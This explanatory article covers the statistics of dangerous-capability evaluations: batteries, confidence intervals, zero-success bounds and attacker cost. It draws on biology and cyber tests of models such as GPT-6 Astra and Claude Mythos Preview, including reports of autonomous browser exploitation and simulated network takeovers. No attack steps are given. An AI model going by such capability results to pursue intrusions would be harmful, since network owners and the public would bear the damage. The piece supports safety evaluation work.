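# Tests for dangerous AI capabilities: how precise they are and when a longer test is worth its cost

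## What a dangerous-capability battery measures and how its result can be wrong

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause severe harm, such as breaking into a protected computer network or making a biological weapon. AI developers run these tests before they release a model, and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run their own. Each test covers only a narrow skill, so evaluators use a set of tests, called a battery, to judge one or more dangerous capabilities. The scores inform decisions about whether to release a model, to whom, and with which safeguards. Longer batteries take more money and expert time, so a designer has to know what the extra length improves and which errors it leaves in place.

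A skill can be impressive without being dangerous. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, counts a capability as dangerous when it weakens a real constraint on a credible path to harm. Whether it does depends on who is using the model. For example, advice on growing a virus may help a novice a lot but makes little difference to a virologist.

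### The biology battery for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The company's Preparedness Framework, its own rules for severe risks, sets capability thresholds at which OpenAI requires safeguards. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. It reaches the Critical threshold if it helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the full engineering cycle without human intervention.

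OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the release, reports four current biology tests for each threshold. An item is one question or task in a test, and a run is a model's single attempt at an item. The score summarises the runs, usually as the share that succeeded.

| Test | Threshold | Items | Cut-off score | Astra's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multimodal Troubleshooting Virology | High | 322 questions | 31% | 55.78% (63.11%) |
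| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | High | 108 questions | 54% | 41.36% (45.37%) |
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | High | 60 questions | 80% | 63.33% (90.00%) |
| TroubleshootingBench | High | 156 questions | 36.4% | 48.44% (63.46%) |
| AAV Capsid Packaging Prediction | Critical | 1,100 sequences | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| SHP2 Protein Function Prediction | Critical | about half of 411 mutations, in three assays | 0.60 | 0.40 |
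| Coronavirus–ACE2 Cell-Entry Screen | Critical | held-out pairings of 3 viruses with 35 receptors | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Phage–plasmid Co-evolution | Critical | mutations over 30 days of an experiment | 9.40 (lower is better) | 12.58 |

The figures in brackets count refusals as successes. For the Critical tests the table gives the better score where OpenAI reports two.

All four High tests concern laboratory troubleshooting, because OpenAI hypothesises that hands-on know-how is one of the main things a novice lacks. The virology questions describe a laboratory scenario and list four to ten statements, and the model earns credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote out 52 protocols they had used and made three questions from each by introducing an error. In the Critical tests, the model instead predicts the results of biological experiments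 it has not seen, such as how well variants of a viral shell will package, and the score measures how closely the predictions match the laboratory data.

OpenAI calls the cut-off scores "indicative thresholds". They are easy to confuse with the threshold itself, which is a level of real-world capability, not a test score. For three of the High tests, OpenAI took the cut-off from the 80th percentile of a small group of human experts: 36 for the virology questions, 19 for ProtocolQA and 12 for TroubleshootingBench. The 80th percentile of 12 people depends on the results of two or three of them, so the cut-off is also uncertain.

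Astra scored above the cut-off on three of the four High tests, and OpenAI decided to treat it as High, as a precaution. Astra missed the cut-off on all four Critical tests, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical in biology.

One of those High results depends entirely on how OpenAI counted refusals. Astra's plain score on the 60 tacit-knowledge questions corresponds to 38 correct answers, and the cut-off corresponds to 48. Counting refusals and evasive answers as successes raises Astra's total to 54. OpenAI trains its models to decline some questions about dangerous biology, so a model that declines may well know the answer, but nobody knows how many of the 16 added questions Astra could have answered.

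This is a problem of elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, training and number of attempts that evaluators use to bring out a model's best performance. For the Critical tests, OpenAI also ran a "helpful-only" version of Astra, without the usual training to refuse. The company describes the refusal-adjusted scores as a conservative upper bound on performance, and its evaluations in general as a lower bound on potential capabilities. These can both be true, because the adjusted score is the most that Astra could have earned on those items in that set-up, and Astra might have earned more in a better one.

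### Chance error and bias

A score can be wrong in two ways, which an example with invented numbers helps to separate. Suppose a model can solve exactly half of all tasks of some kind, and an evaluator draws 100 of them at random and gives the model one run at each. If the evaluator repeated this many times with fresh draws, about seven scores in ten would fall between 45% and 55%, and nearly all would fall between 40% and 60%. This scatter is called chance error. The standard error, here 5 percentage points, is the typical distance between a measured score and the average score from endless repetition of the same sampling.

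Now suppose that the testing software stops the model too early on one in five of the tasks it would have solved. The model's ability is still 50%, but its scores now scatter around 40%. The missing 10 points are bias, an error that pushes every repetition the same way. Suppose also that the evaluator flags any model that scores 45% or more. With 100 items, luck would lift this model to the cut-off in about 18% of repetitions. With 10,000 items, the standard error falls to half a point, so the evaluator wrongly clears the model practically every time.

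Bias can also inflate a score. ExploitBench, one of the cybersecurity tests in the Astra battery, contains 41 known flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine, and the model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI believes that prior exposure to published flaws may have inflated the result. On one item, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, but recalled a different published flaw and used that one to take control of the program. Adding more flaws from the same period would not have corrected any such inflation.

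A confidence interval expresses chance error as a range. It is calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. The "true value" here is the score the test would average over many repetitions. In the invented example that is 40%, so a narrow interval around 40% would exclude the model's real ability, and a reader could not tell this from the interval.

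A test's reliability is the share of the variation in scores between models that reflects real differences rather than chance. A test can become less reliable as models improve. If every new model scores close to 100% on ExploitBench, the small remaining differences will be mostly due to chance, even though each score is quite precise. OpenAI suspects that two of its four High biology tests are at or near saturation, the point where a test's scores no longer distinguish stronger models, and is considering whether to retire them.

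### These items, or the tasks they stand for

Astra's score of 48.44% on TroubleshootingBench can serve as an estimate of both how well it does on the benchmark's 156 questions and how well it would do on other troubleshooting questions of the same sort. The uncertainty differs between the two estimates.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the two quantities benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, publication AI 800-3 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of items, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential items similar to those in the set.

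If only the 156 questions matter, repeating the test means asking the same questions again, and the score changes only because the model answers some of them differently from one run to the next. If the questions stand for a larger class, repeating the test means drawing new ones, which adds to the error because some draws happen to suit the model better than others. *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, compares models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Its intervals are wider for generalized accuracy, which concerns the larger class, than for benchmark accuracy, which concerns only the fixed questions. For some pairs of models, the difference on the fixed questions was larger than chance would easily explain, but not once the analysts allowed for the choice of questions.

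The share of error from each source varies between tests, and the score alone doesn't show it. The same work at NIST includes two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a public collection of reasoning problems, on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. One task consists of word problems about small tables of data, the other of arguments that the model has to judge valid or invalid. When questions were repeated, the models were more consistent on the table problems than on the arguments, but their success varied more between different table problems. An evaluator who wanted to generalise from the table problems would therefore gain relatively little by repeating them and more by writing new ones.

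Benchmark accuracy is sometimes the right quantity to measure. OpenAI built Sandbox Bench from 22 challenges modelled on the kind of software it uses internally, and Astra solved 10 of them. If OpenAI wants to decide which of those components to harden first, it needs to know how Astra did on these particular challenges, and how Astra would do on a new one matters less.

A release decision usually depends on how the model would handle questions outside the test. Someone who wants to misuse Astra will ask about their own protocol and their own failed experiment, not the 156 questions in TroubleshootingBench. The developer therefore needs generalized accuracy, with its wider interval, and a clear idea of the class of questions that the items represent. Strictly, the TroubleshootingBench items represent something like "questions that scientists with doctorates would write about protocols they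 have used", and a novice trying to make a pathogen may get stuck on other things.

No interval covers that last gap. It is a matter of validity, the degree to which a score supports the claim someone makes from it. Two biology results cited by CSIS show how wide the gap can be. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as people with only the internet. In a trial where 153 participants did the laboratory work, AI models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether they completed the multi-stage task. The trial did not test newer models such as Astra, and a non-significant result does not prove that there was no effect. But a developer who wants to use a protocol-writing score to support a claim about laboratory success needs a further argument.

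### Claims of presence and claims of absence

Evaluators use batteries to support two opposite claims: that a model has a capability, and that it lacks the capability or has it only below a stated level. Evidence for one claim can't be used to support the other.

A single success can show that a model has a dangerous capability, provided that the success is genuine. In cybersecurity, OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. Its experts told the model to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser, and gave it no hints. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack, but the experts then found that the copy of the browser they had supplied lacked some of its normal protections. They asked the model to adapt the attack to the official release, and it succeeded after a further 12 hours. The first attack alone would have supported a weaker claim. NIST acknowledges in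 *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that automated tests cannot meet every objective of an evaluation, and this expert-supervised experiment on a real target gave OpenAI evidence it could not have got from a percentage score on a fixed set of tasks.

One verified success is enough to show that a model can do something at least once, even if it fails elsewhere. Astra's browser attack therefore still counts, although Irregular, a security company that also tested Astra, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. The failures do matter for claims about how widely Astra can succeed. One of OpenAI's two conditions for Critical is that a model can develop such attacks against "many hardened real-world critical systems". Astra broke one browser and one operating system, which is a thin sample for "many".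 A claim about how often or how widely a model can succeed needs a sample, with all the uncertainty described above.

Showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability is harder than showing that it has one, because a low score has several possible causes. The model may lack the capability, but it may also have had too little time or the wrong tools, or it may succeed so rarely that a short test missed it. The test items may also have measured the wrong thing. To support a claim of absence, an evaluator has to show that each of these other explanations is unlikely and that a model with the capability would have scored higher.

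Astra's results on the Critical biology tests show that it lacks the Critical capability only if a model with that capability would score above the cut-offs, and this condition is the weak point. OpenAI set the cut-offs for the three new tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and says this was difficult. It reports no score from any model or team known to have the Critical capability. Astra's 0.40 on the protein test is clearly below the cut-off of 0.60, but whether a model that could help design a new pathogen would score above 0.60 is a matter of expert opinion. Having Astra predict 1,000 more mutations would make its score more precise but would not show whether the cut-off is in the right place.

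Developers also argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability by comparing it with a model they have already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 notes that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. This saves work, but any error in the earlier assessment carries over, and a model can be weaker overall and still stronger at one dangerous task.

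Often the evidence shows neither that a capability is present nor that it is absent. In August 2026, before reaching its verdict on Astra's cyber capabilities, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not "rule out" the Critical level. It lacked evidence that the capability was absent but had not yet claimed that it was present. Its High rating in biology is similarly unsettled, because OpenAI adds that further laboratory studies may change the conclusion. The developer's decision rule determines what happens in such cases. Under OpenAI's precautionary rule, a battery too weak to settle the question leads to more safeguards, whereas a developer that waited for proof of the capability would release the model with fewer safeguards on the same scores.

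## Reading the confidence interval around a score

Published scores often come without a confidence interval, but a reader who knows how many items lie behind a score can usually compute one. If a model succeeds on k of n independent items, its score is p = k/n, and the standard error of the score is:

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Astra's plain score on OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test, for example, corresponds to 38 correct answers out of 60, which gives p = 0.633 and a standard error of 6.2 percentage points. The formula assumes one run per item. If a score averages several runs of each item, the formula tends to overstate the standard error, and the spread of the item averages gives a better estimate.

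The simplest 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, because 95% of a normal distribution (the bell curve) lies within that distance of its centre. For Astra, it runs from 51.1% to 75.5%. Miller (2024) set out this approach for language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. He treats the items as random draws from a much larger pool, so his interval describes generalized accuracy. He also asks developers to report the number of questions and the standard error with every score.

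### Four intervals for the same score

The normal interval assumes that the average score follows a bell curve. The central limit theorem justifies this when there are many independent results, however the individual results are distributed. The bell curve fits badly when there are few items or the score is near 0% or 100%, and three other methods work better in those cases. The table applies all four methods to Astra's tacit-knowledge score with refusals counted as successes (54 of 60), and to a model that succeeds in 3 of 10 runs.

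| Method | 54 of 60 | 3 of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 82.4% to 97.6% | 1.6% to 58.4% |
| Wilson | 79.9% to 95.3% | 10.8% to 60.3% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 79.5% to 96.2% | 6.7% to 65.2% |
| Bayesian beta | 79.8% to 95.3% | 10.9% to 61.0% |

OpenAI's cut-off on this test is 80%. For a score of 54 out of 60, the normal interval lies entirely above the cut-off but the other three intervals do not, so the choice of method can change how a result is interpreted.

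The Wilson interval goes through every possible true success rate and keeps those that are within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score. It computes the standard error from the candidate rate, whereas the normal interval computes it from the observed score. With z = 1.96, the limits are:

[ p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

This pulls the centre of the interval towards 50% and keeps both ends between 0% and 100%.

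The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. For 3 successes in 10, the lower limit is 6.7%, the success rate at which a model would get 3 or more successes only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is the rate at which it would get 3 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. For k successes in n attempts, software can compute the lower limit as the 2.5% point of a Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution and the upper limit as the 97.5% point of a Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution.

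The Bayesian interval, called a credible interval, starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each success rate was before the test. If every rate was equally plausible, then after k successes in n attempts the true rate has a Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of it. Anyone who accepts the prior can say that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside the interval. A 95% confidence interval doesn't justify that statement about a single result, because its 95% is how often the method would produce an interval containing the true rate if the test were repeated many times.

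The Wilson interval is a good default for a single pass-or-fail score. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared methods on small evaluations and recommends it. Clopper-Pearson suits an evaluator who needs a guarantee that the method captures the true rate at least 95% of the time, for instance because another party will contest the result, but it gives a wider interval. The Bayesian method is useful when the evaluator wants a probability or has to combine several uncertain rates. The normal interval is adequate when the test has several hundred items and the score is well away from 0% and 100%. It also handles scores that are not pass-or-fail.

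All four methods, as given here, assume independent items. TroubleshootingBench has three questions on each protocol, and related items like these usually make the true uncertainty larger than the calculated intervals reflect, as a later section explains.

### How badly the normal interval does on short tests

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova measured the problem by simulation in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025). They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four test lengths (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). They counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate, a figure called coverage. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage.

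With 100 items, the 95% normal interval covered the true rate only 92.5% of the time, so it missed 1.5 times as often as it should. Coverage was worse on shorter tests. Bootstrap intervals, which are made by resampling the observed results many times, also covered the true rate less than 95% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% even on very short tests, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

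Some of the misses occur when a model answers every item correctly. For example, a hypothetical model with a true success rate of 95% will get a perfect score on a 20-item test in about 36% of repetitions. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the normal interval contains only 100% and excludes the true rate. The Wilson interval for the same result runs from 84% to 100%. The normal interval fails in the same way at zero successes, which the next section covers.

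Averaging coverage over all success rates can hide low coverage at particular rates, even for the better methods. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) plots coverage separately for each combination of test length and success rate. Wilson coverage usually stays within 2.5 percentage points of 95%, but drops to 89% when the test has 11 items and the true success rate is 95%. Clopper-Pearson coverage almost never falls below 95%.

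Miller disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues less than the titles of their papers suggest. Miller offers the normal method for evaluations with many questions, and his examples mostly have thousands. Bowyer and colleagues accept that it works there. They decline to say how many items a test needs before the method is safe. Their longest simulated test had 100 items, so the "few hundred" in their full title is a judgement, not a measured boundary. They favour the alternatives on practical grounds, because these are as easy to compute and no worse on long tests.

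Dangerous-capability tests tend to be short because expert-written items are expensive. For Astra's score of 55.78% on 322 virology questions, the normal and Wilson intervals differ by only about a tenth of a percentage point at either end. For a score of 54 out of 60, the lower ends differ by two and a half percentage points, which was enough to move the interval across the cut-off.

### Three successes in ten, then six

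The UK AI Security Institute tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network that the model must attack in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs. In May, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model finished it in 6 of 10.

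The Clopper-Pearson intervals are about 7% to 65% for the April result and 26% to 88% for the second. So the April result is compatible with a model that succeeds about once in 15 attempts and with one that succeeds in about two out of three.

Given nine successes in the 20 runs, Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance would split them at least as unevenly as three and six if both versions were equally capable. This probability, called the p-value, is about 0.37, so chance could easily produce this split. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. If the older checkpoint still had 3 successes in 10 runs, the newer one would have needed 9 to reach that level, since even 8 gives a p-value of 0.07.

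The newer checkpoint is probably stronger, even though the difference isn't statistically significant. If every success rate was equally plausible beforehand, the same 20 runs give about a 90% probability that the newer checkpoint has the higher rate. But with only ten runs of each version, the size of the difference is very uncertain. An interval for it, built from the two Wilson intervals, runs from 12 points worse to 60 points better. The institute would have needed about 40 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 30% and 60%.

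The institute had other reasons to call the newer checkpoint stronger. That checkpoint finished a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs, while the April version had never finished it.

These intervals cover only repeated attempts at one network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes The Last Ones as a single task, so in the terms used here the ten runs are ten attempts at one item. A thousand runs would measure the success rate on that network very precisely but wouldn't show how the model does on a different one. The 32 steps don't help much either, because they are far from independent: a model has to complete the earlier ones to reach the later ones.

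An evaluator has to test a sample of networks to generalise to others, and in May the institute had only two. It also notes that neither has active defenders and that a model is not penalised for setting off alerts. The results therefore support a claim about small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered.

Even the bottom of the April interval is worrying if an attacker can retry. A model that succeeds 6.7% of the time has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

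Error bars and shaded bands can represent different things on different charts. On the institute's chart of steps completed, the shaded band shows the lowest and highest result across runs. Adding runs can widen this band but never narrow it, whereas a confidence interval generally narrows with more runs. For its chart of the length of tasks that models can complete, the institute resampled both tasks and runs, so those bands also reflect the choice of tasks.

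### Placing an interval against a threshold

A confidence interval can lie entirely below a cut-off score, entirely above it, or on both sides of it. Astra's plain tacit-knowledge score has a Wilson interval of 50.7% to 74.4%, entirely below the 80% cut-off, so chance is a poor explanation for the miss. Its virology interval, about 50% to 61%, is entirely above that test's 31% cut-off. When Astra's refusals count as successes, the tacit-knowledge interval is 79.9% to 95.3%, which includes the 80% cut-off.

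If the interval includes the cut-off, the test result doesn't establish which side of it the model belongs on. More items may resolve this. As an invented example, suppose a model scores 45% and the cut-off is 50%. With 100 items, the Wilson interval is 35.6% to 54.8%. With 1,000 items and the same score, it is 41.9% to 48.1%, which is entirely below the cut-off. If nobody can write more items, the developer has to rely on a decision rule. Under a precautionary rule, the developer clears the model only if the whole interval lies below the cut-off.

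Evaluators who care about error in only one direction can use a one-sided bound, which puts the entire 5% risk of error at one end and replaces 1.96 with 1.645. For a score of 54 out of 60, the one-sided lower bound is 81.8%, which is above the cut-off that fell inside the two-sided interval. An evaluator who chose between the two methods after seeing the score could pick the one that gave the verdict they wanted, so the test plan should specify which to use.

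Evaluators can use the same arithmetic before running a test to work out what it can establish. On a 60-item test with an 80% cut-off, the Wilson interval lies entirely below the cut-off only if the model gets 41 or fewer right. A model with a true rate of 64% will score that low about four times in five, but a model with a true rate of 75% will do so only about 15% of the time. A 60-item test can therefore establish that a model is below the cut-off if its true rate is far below, but usually not if it is just below.

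### Comparing two models

Two models' intervals can overlap even when the difference between their scores is too large for chance to explain easily, so overlap doesn't show that the models are equally good. This happens because the standard error of the difference between two independent scores is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which is smaller than SE_A + SE_B.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A scores 45% on 300 items and model B scores 55% on 300 different ones. The normal intervals are 39.4% to 50.6% and 49.4% to 60.6%. They overlap, but the interval for the difference is 2 to 18 points, which excludes zero. An evaluator comparing two models should therefore compute the interval for the difference.

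When both models take the same items, the evaluator can do better by pairing the results. Some items are hard for every model, and comparing the models item by item removes that shared difficulty. Miller gives the paired standard error as:

SE_paired = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 · r · SE_A · SE_B )

Here r is the correlation between the two models' item scores. The more the two models' hard items overlap, the smaller the error.

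For pass-or-fail items, only those on which the models disagree help show which is better. In another invented example of 100 items, both models solve 45, only A solves 15, only B solves 5, and neither solves 35. A scores 60% and B scores 50%. Ignoring the pairing gives an interval of −4 to 24 points for the difference, while the paired interval is about 1 to 19 points. McNemar's test, the usual paired test for such data, calculates the probability that 20 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 15 to 5. This probability is the p-value, 0.04.

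Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that normal intervals missed the true value too often on very short tests, even when paired. They recommend a paired Bayesian method instead.

A designer can rearrange these formulas to find the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest difference the test would reliably detect. This requires choosing a significance level and a power. The significance level is the false-alarm rate when there is no difference, usually 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a difference of the stated size, often set at 80%. With those values and a two-sided test, the minimum detectable effect is about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference.

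Miller works through an example in which item difficulty varies evenly from 0 to 1, the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, and the score on each item has no run-to-run noise. He concludes that the evaluator needs 969 questions to detect a difference of 3 points, but he makes an arithmetic slip. He writes that pairing cuts the variance by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9, when his formula cuts it by half, to 1/12. The corrected number is 727 questions.

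Real pass-or-fail runs are noisy, and with one run per item the same assumptions require about 3,600 questions. Under these conditions, a 322-item test can reliably detect a difference of about 10 points between two models, and a 60-item test can detect about 23 points. This weakens the argument that a new model is safe because it scores no higher than one the developer has already assessed, since on a 60-item test the new model could be well ahead without the difference being statistically significant.

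When a report makes many comparisons, some differences will also look significant by luck. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a published ranking of nine models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions. After correcting for all 36 pairwise comparisons, he found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. He had only overall scores, so he couldn't run a paired analysis, which compares models question by question and might have confirmed more of the gaps.

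Such corrections reduce false alarms but make real differences easier to miss. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that in safety work a missed danger is worse than a false alarm. They recommend lenient corrections and want researchers to publish both corrected and uncorrected p-values.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The same reasoning applies to comparisons between groups of people. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the laboratory trial mentioned in the first section and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on tasks that model the steps for producing a virus from its genetic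 sequence, using harmless materials. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), against five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The one-sided p-value is 0.759, so the trial gave no evidence that the models helped. But the interval is wide enough that the models could have doubled the success rate or cut it by three quarters. There were only nine successes in all, so one or two more in either group would have changed the ratio considerably.

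When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the language-model group to succeed. About 75 people per group would have detected that gap with 90% power. The tasks turned out to be much harder. Afterwards, they calculated that the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling. An exact calculation for their one-sided Fisher test, with a baseline of 6.6%, gives a lower power for the tripling, about 59%.

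On the same basis, the smallest effect the trial could detect with 80% power was a rise from 6.6% to about 21%, a little over three times the baseline rate. To detect a doubling, the researchers would have needed at least 250 people in each group.

Whether the trial was too small therefore depends on the size of effect that matters. Vaccaro and colleagues advise researchers to name the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern (their example is a fivefold increase) and to plan for 95% power to detect it. The trial meets that standard for a fivefold increase, and the top of its interval, 2.62, is well below five. But the trial is inconclusive for someone who would worry about a doubling, because the interval extends above two. For non-significant results, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, in which the researcher states beforehand which effects are too small to matter,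 then checks whether the interval lies within those limits.

Because the core tasks produced so few successes, Hong and colleagues also combined all five laboratory tasks in a Bayesian model. They estimated that language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any benefit. This estimate uses more of the data than the main result and suggests a modest benefit, but it deserves less weight than a planned analysis because the researchers decided on it after seeing how few people had finished. For completing the whole core sequence rather than a single task, the Bayesian model gives a ratio of 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

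Like the intervals for the simulated network, these leave out some uncertainty. They account for chance differences among similar novices, but not for what people better at using the models would achieve.

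## What a result of no successes shows

If a model fails every run, the normal-approximation interval contains only 0%, as though the test had proved that the model never succeeds. An evaluator can get a usable upper bound by finding the lowest success rate that would make so many failures in a row unlikely.

A model with success rate p fails one run with probability 1 − p, and fails n independent runs with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

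p_upper = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A model with a true rate above the bound would have less than a 5% chance of failing every run. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Runs, all failed | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 45.1% | 60% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
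| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 299 | 0.997% | 1.003% |

If a model fails 20 attempts in a row, its success rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. To exclude a rate of 1% at the same confidence, an evaluator needs 299 failures in a row.

Sorzano, Tabas-Madrid and colleagues (2017), in *Sample Size for Pilot Studies and Precision Driven Experiments*, apply the formula to infections in laboratory animals. Animal facilities typically test 10 animals. If all ten are healthy, up to 26% of the colony could still be infected. (They print 29.96%, which comes from the approximation and not from their exact formula.)

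This bound is one-sided. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval for 20 failures reaches 16.8%.

### What the failures are a sample of

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network described above. The AI Security Institute had also given Claude Opus 4.6 ten runs with the same budget of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Opus 4.6 never finished, but its true success rate could still be as high as 26%. Claude Opus 4.5 had only five runs at the full budget, so its true rate could be as high as 45%.

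Mythos Preview finished three attacks in ten runs, and Opus 4.6 finished none in ten. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.21 for this difference, so it is weak evidence that Mythos Preview was better. The average number of steps completed, 22 for Mythos Preview and 16 for Opus 4.6, is more informative because it also draws on the runs that failed.

Like Mythos Preview's successes, these failures concern a single network. A bound based on several different challenges applies more widely but can still be loose. Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges that an outside company set it. Even if those seven were a random sample of similar challenges, Astra might still be able to solve up to 35% of such challenges. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski study when a limited set of tests can support a claim about a whole family of tasks. They find that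 when the tests come from several environments, the number needed depends on a measure of how widely the environments differ.

The bound also applies only to the set-up the evaluator used. The AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that models got further into two simulated networks as their token budgets grew, with no sign of a plateau. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 failed at least one attempt at one of the institute's six longest cyber tasks, but it solved that task on every attempt without the cap. More runs under the cap would have given a more precise estimate of the success rate with the cap, but the rate without it would have remained unknown.

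What a result of no successes shows also depends on where the model failed. The April version of Mythos Preview never finished Cooling Tower, a network built around industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came first, so the AI Security Institute warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The institute didn't give the number of attempts, so readers can't calculate an upper bound on its success rate.

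Some scoring rules hide rare successes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* counts a task as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two of five runs, so that a single lucky success doesn't count. A model that solves a task 10% of the time has a 92% chance of missing that standard. The rule suits the paper's purpose of studying progress between generations of models, but it would be a poor way to show that a dangerous capability is absent.

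### Choosing the rate to exclude

No number of failures can rule out every success rate above zero, so an evaluator has to decide what success rate would matter. That depends on how many times an attacker could try. A model with a 1% success rate has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.634).

The calculation can also start from the attacker. Suppose an attacker could make m attempts and the developer will accept a chance q that at least one succeeds. The rate to exclude is then:

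p₀ = 1 − (1 − q)^(1/m)

If an attacker can make 100 attempts and the acceptable chance of the attacker succeeding is 10%, p₀ is about 0.105%. The evaluator then needs 2,844 runs without a success, or about 28 runs for every attempt the attacker could make. If the developer accepts a 50% chance, the ratio falls to 4.3. When the evaluator makes only as many runs as the attacker could, a result of no successes shows only that the attacker's chance of success is below 95%.

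A developer with other reasons to believe that a model is far from a dangerous level can accept a looser bound. AISI, the UK institute, sets out a template for arguing that a system is not capable enough to be unacceptably unsafe. The argument combines evaluation results with evidence that the evaluators brought out the model's best performance. AISI considers it a good argument for systems of low capability, but thinks that confidence in it should fall as results approach the threshold. A model that fails at the first step of every run is probably further from the threshold than one that fails at the last step, even though both score zero.

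### Turning a rate into an attacker's bill

An attacker's budget often limits how many attempts they can make. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* therefore proposes measuring the expected cost per success, the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeed. If an average run costs c and succeeds with probability p, this is c/p.

In one of Irregular's examples, a model had to exploit a misused cryptographic scheme. It succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 per run, so a success cost $224 on average. In the other, the model had to move through a network and exploit a known flaw. It succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 per run, or $965 per success. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat both challenges as practically solved, since many attackers could afford those sums.

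Because of luck, an attacker may need far more or far fewer attempts than the average. An attacker who pays about $225 for 59 attempts at the first challenge has a 64% chance of at least one success. Raising that chance to 95% takes 175 attempts and about $670.

The measured rate is also uncertain. Irregular does not state how many runs it made, but one success in 24 would give 4.16%. If so, the Clopper-Pearson interval for the success rate runs from 0.1% to 21%, and the expected cost could be between $190 and $38,000.

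When every run at a challenge fails, the evaluator's spending can be used to estimate a minimum cost per success. After n failed runs costing c each, the success rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence, so the expected cost per success is above about cn/3, or a third of the total spent. Irregular asks evaluators to report how much they spent before giving up on a task, and contrasts a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 with one abandoned after $2. If the $10,000 paid for many runs of similar cost, a success costs at least about $3,300 on average. Spending $2 supports a minimum of less than a dollar.

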